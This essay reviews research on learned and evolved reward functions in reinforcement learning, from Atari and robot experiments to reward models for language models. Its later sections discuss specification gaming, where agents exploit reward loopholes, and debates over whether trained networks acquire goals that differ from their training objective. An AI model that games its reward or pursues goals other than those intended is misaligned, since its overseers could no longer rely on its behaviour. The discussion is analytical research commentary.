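Suppose an agent goes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and left otherwise. It starts at θ = 0, so p is 0.5. Going right earns an extra reward of η and leads to two more meals than going left. If the agent learns only from the extra reward, its expected reward is ηp, which has a slope of ηp(1 − p) = 0.25η with respect to θ. With a step size of 0.1, θ moves from 0 to θ′ = 0.025η, so dθ′/dη is 0.025. The average number of meals rises by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 per unit of θ′. Multiplying these two rates gives 0.0125 meals per unit of η, which is positive, so the method raises η.

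Zheng and colleagues first tested the learned reward on 15 Atari video games, with five runs of 50 million steps for each agent and game. The baseline was an established learning method that used only the score. Adding the learned reward led to higher scores in all 15 games, and in nine of them the gain was more than 10% on a scale based on human scores. In 13 games, the learned reward also did better than a constant bonus for staying alive.

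Winning all 15 games is weaker evidence than it seems. Zheng and colleagues kept the baseline's default settings, but tried six sizes of extra reward and four values of another setting for their agent, and reported the best result for each game. If they tried all 24 combinations, a useless extra reward would have beaten the baseline by luck in 24 games out of 25 on average, and in all 15 games 54% of the time. Luck is less likely to explain the large gains, but the comparison also leaves out the computation used to search for the best settings.

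The baseline's reward also differed from the game score, because both agents limited each change in score to between −1 and 1 for learning. An event worth 10 points therefore counted as much as one worth 200.

The results with five simulated robots are more convincing, because Zheng and colleagues did not tune their method separately for each robot. To make learning harder, they delivered the score only as a sum every 20 steps, while the learned reward was available at every step. Over ten runs of a million steps each, the learned reward clearly improved performance for four robots and worsened it for the fifth, a four-legged model called Ant. It also beat the bonus for staying alive on four robots and matched it on one, although they had tuned the bonus for each robot.

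In another test, the policy learned from the extra reward alone, while the reward network still learned from the score. Three of the five robots did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one did better. The extra reward alone contained enough information to teach complex movement. But the experimenters had created the delay, so the results show that a learned reward can fill gaps in a task score, not that these robots needed a different goal.

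Both agents had the same amount of experience, so the baseline comparison accounts for the experience needed to learn the reward, but not the computing time for the second network. The method also evaluates a reward by its effect on the next policy update, so exploration that lowers the score now but raises it much later counts for little.

### Rewards learned over many lives

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) came closer to the nested searches of Singh and colleagues. Each agent starts life with a random policy and faces a randomly drawn task. It learns from the intrinsic reward alone, and only the reward function passes to the next life. The outer search evaluates that function by the agent's total task score over its life.

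Tracing the effect of a reward through thousands of policy updates would take too much computation. Zheng and colleagues therefore trace it through only five, and train another network to predict the score for the rest of the agent's life. This prediction allows exploration to get credit before its benefits arrive. The reward function also has a memory of everything the agent has done, so it can reward the first visit to an object and penalise later ones.

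In one task, a small room contains three objects, and reaching any of them ends the episode. At the start of each life, object A gets a value between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. These values stay the same for all 50 episodes. An agent that always goes to C scores 0.25 per episode on average. If it tries A once, it gives up an average of 0.25 in that episode, but can then keep to the better of A and C, which yields about 0.40 per episode. Over a whole life, trying A and C once each and then choosing the better one earns about 19.3, compared with 12.5 for always choosing C.

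The learned reward led new agents to do almost exactly this. It rewarded going to A and C in the first few episodes, then favoured whichever of the two was better, and penalised B throughout. In another version, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. Shortly before each swap, the reward for the agent's usual choice turned negative, which made the agent's behaviour less fixed and helped it adapt.

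In a larger world with four rooms, a hidden goal stayed in the same place throughout each life. The learned reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the goal, and then going back there. Standard rewards for novelty or surprise kept drawing the agent elsewhere after it had found the goal. In a fourth task, the agent had to collect a key before it could open any of three boxes. Agents that learned from the task score never learned to open a box, while those with the learned reward explored almost as well as possible.

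Performance fell in all four tasks when Zheng and colleagues removed the reward function's memory. The function therefore supplied some information that a more capable agent could have remembered itself, as the reward for neglected actions did in the hidden-food test. Performance also fell in three of the tasks when they judged the reward by single episodes instead of whole lives. In those three, trying an uncertain object could bring an immediate loss.

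The baselines in these tests included the task score itself. Agents trained with the baselines started with no knowledge from earlier lives, whereas the learned reward function had been trained on a great many. For the task with three objects, the published settings imply about 256 million steps of training (200,000 updates, each using 64 lives and five stretches of four steps). A life in that task lasts at most 500 steps, so the outer search used the equivalent of more than half a million lives. The comparison doesn't count this training, although an engineer would have to complete it before the first useful agent was ready.

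It is fairer to compare the learned reward with other methods that use experience from earlier lives. One of these, RL², passes on a policy with a memory that continues throughout life. It performed well from the start and scored higher overall than the learned reward, although agents with the learned reward eventually reached a similar level. MAML, which passes on a policy that can adapt after a few updates, did worse than the learned reward.

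The advantage shifted to the learned reward when the agents' actions changed. When left was swapped with right and up with down, the inherited policies did poorly because they encoded which action to take. The learned reward still worked because it depended on where the agent went, not on which action took it there. It also helped agents that could move diagonally and agents that used Q-learning, though it had been trained with neither.

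This supports the division of labour between reward and learning that Singh and colleagues proposed. The optimal reward may still differ between agents, because a reward can help several kinds of agent without being the best for each.

### Evolved rewards for a team game

Reward learning has also worked in a much larger setting. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag, a team game in which players take the opponents' flag back to their own base. The agents saw only the screen images and won more often than strong human players.

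Each player takes 4,500 actions in a five-minute game, but the result gives only one signal. An agent rewarded only for the result learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave agents a separate reward for each of 13 events, such as picking up a flag, being hit by an opponent or seeing a teammate capture the flag. They trained 30 agents together and adjusted these rewards by selection instead of gradients. When one agent was clearly weaker than another, it copied the stronger agent's policy, rewards and learning settings. Each copied reward and setting then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%.

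Selection favoured agents that won, but the researchers had already decided which events to reward and which to penalise. A 20% change cannot turn a reward into a penalty, so selection could adjust only the sizes of the rewards and penalties. Early in training, the agents' reward for picking up the opponents' flag was high. It later fell, while the reward for hitting an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team capture a flag both doubled.

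To separate the effect of the evolved rewards from other improvements, we can look at a simpler test in which two teammates fetch flags without opponents. None of the agents listed here had trained on this version:

| Training | Reward | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| One agent playing against copies of itself | The game's standard points | 9 |
| Population of 30 | The game's standard points | 14 |
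| Population of 30 | Evolved | 23 |
| Population of 30, with a memory that works at two speeds | Evolved | 37 |

The second and third rows differ only in the reward, so evolving the reward raised the total from 14 flags to 23. Both agents came from populations of the same size under the same kind of selection, so the comparison also controls for most of the computation used by the outer search.

However, the standard points ignore seven of the 13 events, including a teammate picking up the flag. The agents with evolved rewards started with a reward or penalty for all 13. Part of the gain may therefore have come from responding to more events rather than from selecting the right reward sizes. A population that kept its random starting rewards could have tested this. The agent rewarded only for winning also trained alone, so no population learned from the true score.

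Unlike an animal that inherits its rewards, an agent that copied better rewards also copied the skills of the agent that had them, so it did not have to learn the game again. The final rewards were useful for players that were already good, but might have been poor for a beginner.

### Rewards for other agents' success

In Capture the Flag, the evolved rewards helped agents win for their own team. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) uses games in which five agents collect apples and helping others can lower an agent's own score. In Cleanup, apples stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted water supply, but an agent cannot collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back only if some are left nearby, so agents that pick as fast as they can soon have none.

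An agent's reward was its own score plus an extra reward that depended on how many apples each player had recently received. Each apple counted for less as time passed, falling to half its original value after about 27 steps. A small neural network calculated the extra reward, and its weights evolved while each agent learned to play.

Suppose that when an agent spends ten steps cleaning, it collects two fewer apples and the others collect five more. An agent rewarded only for its own apples learns not to clean. If it also gets a reward of 0.5 for every apple the others collect, cleaning raises its total reward by 0.5. But it still collects two fewer apples, so selection on individual scores disfavours this extra reward.

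The experiments followed this logic:

| Extra reward | Choice of players for each game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Almost no apples in Cleanup, poor score in Harvest |
| None | Cooperative agents play together | No improvement |
| Evolved separately for each agent | Random | No improvement in Cleanup, moderate improvement in Harvest |
| Evolved separately for each agent | Cooperative agents play together | Very high scores |
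| The same for all five players, selected by the group's total | Random | Very high scores |

Grouping cooperative agents together helped only when they also had the extra reward. With random groups, selection had to act on the group's total. In Cleanup, the final network mostly rewarded an agent when others received apples. The Harvest network was more complicated, perhaps because agents also had to discourage each other from picking too much.

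All the groups trained in populations of agents whose learning settings also evolved, so the comparison accounts for most of the computation used for selection. But the baseline rewarded each agent for its own score, while the best reward evolved to increase the group's score. Wang and colleagues did not test the obvious fitness-based alternative, which would reward every agent for the group's total. Their results show that rewarding agents for others' success can solve these problems, but not that an evolved reward works better than the group score itself.

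### Reward programs written by language models

Large language models can also produce candidate rewards, because they can write code and have learned enough from text to suggest features that might matter. Each candidate is therefore more likely to be useful than a random change in the genetic programming of Niekum and colleagues, but it still has to pass the same kind of test.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-4 to write reward programs in *Eureka*. They gave it a description of a robot task and the code for the simulated environment, but no example of a reward. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward programs, and a separate learning algorithm trained a robot with each. The search kept the program whose robot scored highest on the task. GPT-4 then received this program and a record of how the values of its parts and the task score had changed during training, and wrote 16 more.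 Each search had five rounds, or 80 trained robots, and the researchers ran five searches per task.

The selected programs beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. They often rewarded different things from the human versions, and in a few cases the two rewards were negatively correlated. The learning algorithm used settings that suited the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage in the comparison.

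Ma and colleagues also trained robots on the task score itself, which is the most important comparison for the argument about fitness. For one group of tasks, they reported results on a scale where this baseline scored 0 and the human reward scored 1. Eureka's programs matched or exceeded the human rewards on all of these tasks, so they also did better than training on the task score. Many of the task scores measure only whether a robot has succeeded, or how far it has got, so they give it little guidance on how to improve. Each final robot had the same amount of training as its rivals, but the comparison leaves out the 400 robots trained during the searches. A robot trained directly on the task score might have closed some of the gap with that much extra training.

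In some tasks, such as driving, people recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write a score for it. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) therefore used human judgement as the outer score. A language model combined and altered reward programs, and a learning algorithm trained an agent with each program. People then watched pairs of agents and chose the better one. Their choices gave each program a rating, like a chess player's, which determined whether it survived.

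In tests of driving, humanoid movement and handling objects, the resulting agents did better than those trained with expert-written rewards or with Eureka. The true score could not serve as a baseline, because a person cannot judge each of millions of practice steps. The study therefore supports the weaker claim that people can select rewards that work better than ones they write. The comparison with expert rewards does not account for the human judgements the search used or all the agents it trained and discarded.

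### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

To train a language model, developers often train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use its ratings as the reward. They usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs that it puts in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that accuracy can be misleading because it does not measure how widely the ratings differ among the answers that the language model actually gives.

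The reason lies in the learning rule. Let π(y) be the probability of answer y, r(y) its reward and V the average reward. The direction in which learning changes the model is

𝔼[ (r(y) − V) ∇ log π(y) ]

where ∇ log π(y) is the change that would make y more likely. If all the model's usual answers get nearly the same reward, r(y) − V is close to zero for each of them, and the model hardly changes. More precisely, the size of this average cannot exceed the square root of the variance of the reward, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the model. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time they can guarantee becomes ten times as long.

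Suppose there are four possible answers, from worst to best, and two reward models:

| | Worst | Second worst | Second best | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model P | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Reward model Q | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |

Q ranks every pair of answers correctly, while P reverses the two best. But if a language model gives only the two worst answers, half the time each, P separates them by 0.5 and Q by 0.01, so the model initially learns to favour the better one 50 times faster with P. For a stronger model that gives only the two best answers, Q works better, because P would train it to favour the wrong one.

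Even two perfectly accurate reward models can differ in this way. If P gave the second-best answer 0.99 and the best answer 1, it would still teach the weak model faster than Q would, and the strong model more slowly. The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the task, as in the optimal reward framework.

Razin and colleagues confirmed the effect in experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Some reward models with lower accuracy but higher variance raised the true reward faster than more accurate ones. Early in training, using a less accurate reward model could even work better than using the true reward itself. The true reward in these tests came from another reward model, which stood in for human judgement, so the researchers could measure it exactly. They compared existing and specially built reward models, so they spent no compute searching for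 the best one.

P's advantage may not last. With enough training, Q would lead the weak model to the best answer, whereas P would lead it to the second best. A developer could speed up learning from Q by taking larger steps, but these might be too large once the model started to give better answers. The developer could also avoid choosing between P and Q by changing the reward as the model improves, much as the rewards in Capture the Flag changed during training.

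## When a selected reward does worse than fitness

In the example with two reward models, the one that taught a weak language model faster would have misled a stronger one. Any reward chosen for one agent and then used by another carries this risk. The inequality V(r*) ≥ V(r_F) doesn't rule it out, because it compares two rewards for the same agent A over the same range of environments P. Written in full, it is

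V(r*; A, P) ≥ V(r_F; A, P)

The reward r* was selected for agent A and environments P. If a different agent A′ uses it, or the environments change to P′, the definition no longer guarantees that r* does at least as well as r_F.

Let Δ(E) be the extra fitness that r* brings agent A in environment E, compared with r_F. Selection ensures only that the average of Δ(E) over P is not negative, so Δ can be strongly negative in some environments. For an agent in the corridor that looks one step ahead, the reward for steps to the right brings 200 meals if the food is on the right and none if it is on the left, while the fitness-based reward brings 59. The reward for steps to the right is therefore better only if more than 59/200, or about 30%, of corridors have food on the right. If selection favoured this reward when half the corridors had food on the right, and that share later falls to a fifth,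 agents with the reward will average 40 meals instead of 59.

The inequality also concerns true averages, whereas a search has only estimates of them.

### Too few lives in the search

Suppose that food has always been on the right in only a fifth of corridors, so the fitness-based reward is better. A search that tests both rewards in three randomly chosen corridors will select the reward for steps to the right if even one of the three has food on the right, since 200/3 is more than 59. This happens 49% of the time. With 30 corridors, the search selects the worse reward about 13% of the time, and with 300 it almost never does.

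Noisy scores cause a similar error, which grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a search tries 1,000 rewards, each of which really brings 5 meals fewer than the fitness-based reward, and each score has a standard error of 5 meals. The highest of the 1,000 scores will typically be about 16 meals (3.2 standard errors) too high. The winner will seem to bring 11 meals more than the fitness-based reward, when it really brings 5 fewer.

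Booth and colleagues provide a real example of a result that shrank on retesting. They tested one reward with two learning methods that use neural networks, DDQN and A2C. Over ten runs of a million steps each, agents were free of hunger for an average of 232,055 steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C. This was among the largest gaps they found, so they repeated the test with 30 new runs. The new averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large and statistically significant, but it had shrunk by almost half.

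Scoring the winner again on new lives gives an unbiased estimate of its fitness, but it cannot recover a better reward that the search discarded because it scored poorly by chance.

### The same reward with another learner

Booth and colleagues tested how much the ranking of rewards depends on the learner. In their version of Hungry-Thirsty, they ranked 5,196 rewards by how long Q-learning agents stayed free of hunger during training, then changed either the discount factor or the step size and ranked the same rewards again. They tried three discount factors and two step sizes. In a second test, they compared Q-learning with three neural-network methods, DDQN, A2C and PPO, using 107 rewards written by human experts.

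They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ignoring ties, two rankings with correlation τ put a random pair of rewards in the same order with probability (1 + τ)/2:

| Learners compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs of rewards in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, discount factor 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
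| Q-learning, discount factor 0.99 or 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Q-learning, discount factor 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Q-learning, step size 0.25 or 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO or A2C | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO or Q-learning | 0.13 | 57% |
| PPO or DDQN | −0.04 | 48% |
| A2C or DDQN | −0.01 | 50% |
| A2C or Q-learning | −0.08 | 46% |
| DDQN or Q-learning | −0.06 | 47% |

How two rewards rank with one learner therefore predicts how they will rank with another little better than chance. This was true even when the learners used the same algorithm with different step sizes.

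Some of the disagreement must be due to chance, because each position in the rankings is based on only ten runs. If many of the rewards were almost equally good, two rankings made with the same learner would also disagree. The main paper doesn't report such a comparison, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the change of learner. But chance doesn't explain the largest differences, because Booth and colleagues repeated those tests with up to 1,000 new runs.

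One of these tests used a reward of 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Q-learning agents with a discount factor of 0.8 were free of hunger for about 94,000 of 400,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the figure was about 13,000, even though 0.99 is closer to the true goal, which does not discount. A likely reason is that a penalty of 1 at every step has a long-run value of −5 at the lower discount factor and −100 at the higher one. Untried actions look better than familiar ones until the values in the table have fallen that far, so the agent with the higher discount factor may spend most of its training exploring.

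A reward can change rank without falling below the fitness-based one. But with both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the score itself, not any of those the experts had devised to help their agents. The score gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

In other experiments, rewards transferred between learners. The winning reward in Boxes still helped when Dabney and Barto used a form of Sarsa, and the rewards that Zheng and colleagues trained over many lives helped Q-learning agents that had not been used in the training. Those rewards reflected things like which objects were worth visiting, rather than the details of the learning rule. A reward that helps mainly by producing the right amount of early exploration is probably more fragile, because the step size, discount factor and starting values also affect exploration.

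Booth and colleagues argue that engineers may be making a mistake when they fix the reward first and tune everything else afterwards, as many automated design methods do, because the best reward changes with the other settings. They add that a tuned reward can distort comparisons between algorithms. If researchers tune a reward for a complete agent and then remove one component, performance may drop only because the reward no longer suits the remaining components. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend keeping two reward functions, one that defines the true task and another that engineers adjust like any other setting of the learner.

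### Thirty experts in Hungry-Thirsty

The 107 rewards came from a study by Booth and colleagues, who asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, to build the best agent they could for Hungry-Thirsty. Each had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and the four numbers that make up a reward, and could train trial agents during that time. The designers of the ten highest-scoring agents would receive a $10 bonus.

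All the available algorithms could learn from the score itself, but 97% of the experts added something to it. They tried an average of 4.1 different rewards each.

Booth and colleagues checked each final reward by giving it to a program that knew the layout of the world and calculated an almost perfect policy for that reward. They then compared this policy's score with that of the policy the program calculated when the true score was the reward. Of the experts' rewards, 83% passed this test when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. The other 53% would lead an excellent planner to eat less than it could in at least some layouts.

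One expert's reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of these, and 1 when it was neither. In this expert's grid, food and water are three steps apart in the easiest layout and nine in the hardest. If the agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back, we estimate that it averages a reward of about 0.64 per step in the easiest layout but only about 0.40 in the hardest, where it often gets thirsty on the way. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it gets nearly 0.5 per step. So the reward function works when the food is close, but when the food is far away the agent gets the most reward by staying at the water and going hungry. An agent with a fitness-based reward would still eat on about one step in five in the hardest layout.

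Booth and colleagues trace many of the failures to the way the experts thought about reward. In 83% of the sessions, experts ranked the situations by how good they seemed and gave higher numbers to better ones. Being hungry but not thirsty is better than being both hungry and thirsty, so many gave it a positive number. But a learning agent adds up its rewards, so it can keep collecting a small positive reward at every step by staying in that state. Only 30% of the experts made remarks that took this into account.

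The study also found that 15 of 22 experts (68%) had fitted their reward too closely to their learner, but this figure is less convincing. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfitted if another one the same expert had tried did clearly better with at least one of DDQN, PPO and A2C at standard settings. An expert who tried several rewards had many chances to meet this condition, and could do so by luck. The test also left out the expert's own settings, so it does not show that the final reward worked better than the rejected one with those settings. Still, some differences were too large to dismiss. One expert rejected a reward that averaged 138,092 steps without hunger with DDQN and chose one that averaged 1,031.

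### When the world changes

The experts' rewards failed in layouts that were possible from the start but that the designers had not considered carefully enough. A reward that was once a good choice can fail in the same way if the world changes.

Some changes of environment do little harm. The rewards for the dark room and the windy world worked almost as well when Sorg and his colleagues swapped them. In his thesis, Sorg argues that reward functions should generalise well across environments, because the agent works out the consequences of each reward afresh in every new environment, whereas a fixed policy stays the same. This helps only if what the reward favours is still useful. Stepping to the right, for example, is no longer useful in a reversed corridor.

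Selection can itself bring about the change. Suppose the north has 100 meals a day and the south has 50, for 100 animals in total. Going north brings more food while fewer than two thirds of the animals go there, so a reward for going north can spread. If 90 animals go north, each gets 1.1 meals a day, while each of the 10 in the south gets 5. An animal rewarded only for food could learn to move south, but one with a strong reward for going north would stay.

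For this reason, Abrantes and colleagues expect evolved rewards to keep becoming outdated, with no clear fixed point. They do not measure how far the rewards drift from fitness.

Writers on evolution often use the human taste for sugar as an example of a reward that a changed environment has made harmful. The example is plausible, but proving that this selected reward now does worse than fitness would require evidence that people who inherit a stronger liking for sugar leave fewer descendants because of that liking. Evidence that sugar damages health isn't enough, because illness late in life may have little effect on the number of descendants.

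### A more capable agent

Improving the agent can also make a helpful reward harmful. In the six-cell corridor, a reward of 2 for entering cell 2 causes every agent that plans to starve. If we move the reward to cell 4, next to the food, the result depends on how far ahead the agent looks.

An agent that looks one step ahead wanders at random until it reaches cell 3, which takes nine steps on average. It then sees the reward for entering cell 4, and from there it sees the food. It eats every 11 steps, instead of every 17 when only eating is rewarded. An agent that looks two steps ahead also reaches cell 4, but there it sees that stepping back and returning will earn 2, while eating will earn only 1. It therefore steps back every time it reaches cell 4 and never eats.

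| Steps the agent looks ahead | Meals in a life, reward for eating only | Meals with 2 added per entry into cell 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 91 |
| 2 | 91 | 0 |
| 3 | 143 | 0 |
| 4 | 200 | 0 |

If these were the only two candidates, a search using the most short-sighted agent would select the reward for cell 4. If the agent then became slightly better at planning, it would get no meals with that reward, whereas the same improvement would have brought it 32 more meals with the fitness-based reward.

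Abrantes and colleagues call a reward aligned with evolution if maximising it also maximises fitness. This is different from being the optimal reward for a particular agent. The reward for cell 4 helps the weakest planner but is not aligned, so a better planner collects more reward and less food. The reward of 0.1 for each step to the right helps the weakest planner even more, and in this corridor it is also aligned, so a better planner loses nothing by having it. A search that measures fitness with only one agent provides no direct way to choose an aligned reward over an unaligned one that scores equally well.

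None of the simulations discussed so far isolates this effect by giving a reward selected for a weak agent to one that differs only in being more capable. Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment comes close, with lifespan as the limitation. His learning curves show that an agent with the best reward for a life of 25,000 steps keeps eating worms at a steady 0.04 points per step, so it could score at most 2,000 in a life of 50,000 steps. From the rates worked out earlier, an agent with the best reward for the longer life scores about 2,800, and one with the best fitness-based reward scores about 450 less, or 2,350. The reward selected for the shorter life therefore does worse than fitness in the longer one.

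Sorg chose the constant in the fitness-based reward separately for each lifespan, which gives that reward an advantage in this comparison. A constant chosen for 25,000 steps would probably have delayed fishing, but its influence fades with experience, and a fish is always worth more than a worm under the fitness-based reward. The reward selected for the short life punishes fish, so the agent learns more firmly to avoid them as it gains experience.

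The experts judged their rewards by training ordinary learners. When Booth and colleagues gave the final versions to a nearly perfect planner, 16 of the 30 rewards led to worse results than the true score. This was not an outer search, since most experts tried only a few rewards, and some of their choices may have been poor for the original learners too. The result still illustrates how the comparison between a chosen reward and the true score can change as the agent improves.

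Some selected rewards would pass this test. Singh and colleagues' winning reward for Hungry-Thirsty, which they tested in every layout during their search, penalises thirst but also gives a small negative reward to an agent that has just drunk. By the same kind of estimate as before, going back and forth to the food earns about 0.02 per step in the hardest layout, where food and water are 16 steps apart. Staying at the water earns −0.01, so even a perfect planner would go and eat.

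Singh and colleagues accept that a simple fitness-based reward would lead an agent to the best policy if the agent could learn that policy and lived long enough in an unchanging environment. A different reward could still help such an agent learn faster, but this advantage shrinks as learning speeds up.

Engineers call a related failure specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a loophole in its reward without achieving the intended outcome. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, since the algorithm is meant to find ways to collect more reward. In the corridor, however, the reward for cell 4 is a good choice for one planner and a loophole for another, which suggests that whether a reward is badly specified can depend on the agent using it.

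### A written reward as evidence of what the designer wants

If a reward is reliable only in the environments and with the agents it was chosen for, an agent might do better not to take it literally elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea with an agent that treats the reward it receives as evidence about the designer's true aim. The agent assumes that the designer picked this reward because it led to good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind.

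Let r̃ be the reward the designer wrote, r a possible true aim and M the environment the designer was thinking of. The agent assumes that

P(r̃ | r, M) ∝ exp( β × value, judged by r, of the behaviour that r̃ produces in M )

A designer with aim r is thus more likely to write a reward that serves r well in M, and β sets how reliably the designer does so. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the written reward which aims could have led to it. Where those aims call for different actions, the agent can choose an action that is acceptable under all of them.

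If the expert who gave 0.5 for having only one need was thinking of the easy layout, that reward made sense for at least two aims. The expert might have cared only about eating, or might have valued freedom from thirst for its own sake. Both aims call for trips between food and water in the easy layout, so the agent has little reason, based on the reward, to prefer one aim to the other. In the hardest layout, the agent should go and eat if the expert cared only about eating, but stay at the water if the expert valued freedom from thirst. An agent that took the reward literally would stay. An agent that reasoned about the designer would recognise that it doesn't know which to do, and could ask or look for a compromise.

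Booth and colleagues think their results support this approach, because so many rewards worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones. But 17% of the experts' rewards failed even with food and water in adjacent corners. An agent that trusted those rewards in the easy layouts would draw the wrong conclusion about its designer, unless it allowed for a lot of error. Booth and colleagues suggest studying people's systematic mistakes, such as ranking situations without considering how rewards add up, so that an agent could correct for them.

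The method also requires knowing which environments the designer considered. It applies only to engineered rewards, because natural selection has no designer's intention to recover. Even in engineering, it addresses only part of the problem when a designer deliberately departs from the true score to help a weak learner, because the agent would also need information about which learner the reward was meant for.

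### Evolution as an analogy for training AI

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have used evolution to argue about what training may produce. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues consider a training process that searches for a neural network that does well on some objective. The network it finds may itself plan towards a goal, which may differ from the search's objective. Their biological example is human beings, who want many things besides reproductive success and often choose them over having more children, even though evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success.

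Their explanation resembles that of Singh and colleagues. A child that cared only about passing on its genes would have to work out how a hurt toe would affect its chances of having descendants, whereas pain gives children a simple reason to be careful.

However, an agent's "goal" can mean either its reward or what it has learned to pursue. Suppose one agent inherits a reward for steps to the right, while another is rewarded only for food but has learned from long experience that going right leads there. If we put both in a reversed corridor, both at first keep turning right. The second agent finds no food, so its estimates fall, and if it keeps learning and exploring it will eventually go left. The first agent is still rewarded for going right, so it has no reason to change. The first agent goes wrong because its reward differs from fitness, and the second because its learned behaviour no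 longer fits its reward. If learning stopped before the move, as it does when a developer releases a finished network, the two agents could behave identically.

Critics of the analogy build on this distinction. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), argues that evolution shaped the brain's learning rule and reward circuitry, while each person's values develop through learning during their lifetime. On this view, training a neural network corresponds to a human life, and the developer's choice of reward and architecture corresponds to evolution. The fact that people do not pursue fitness then shows that human reward circuitry does not reward fitness, but it doesn't show that a network trained with a given reward will learn to pursue something else.

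In Singh and colleagues' simulations of evolved reward, every agent started with an almost blank table of values, so it inherited no goals apart from the reward. The experiments show that an outer search can favour a reward that differs from fitness, but they did not test whether learning then produces a goal that differs from the reward. This is a good objection to using them as evidence for Hubinger and colleagues' conclusion.

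The objection also does not show that learned goals will match the reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions preceded it, and that a trained agent need not come to value reward for its own sake. What it values would depend on its experiences during training. If he is right, human lives are still relevant evidence, but we should compare people's values with their own reward signals rather than with fitness.

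Training can adjust a network's policy directly, so the analogy with evolution is closer where selection also acts directly on behaviour. In Ackley and Littman's longest run, for example, the agents' inherited actions could serve fitness even if their inherited evaluations did not. But the agents' small networks turned sensations into moves without planning, so we cannot infer from them what goals a planning network would acquire.
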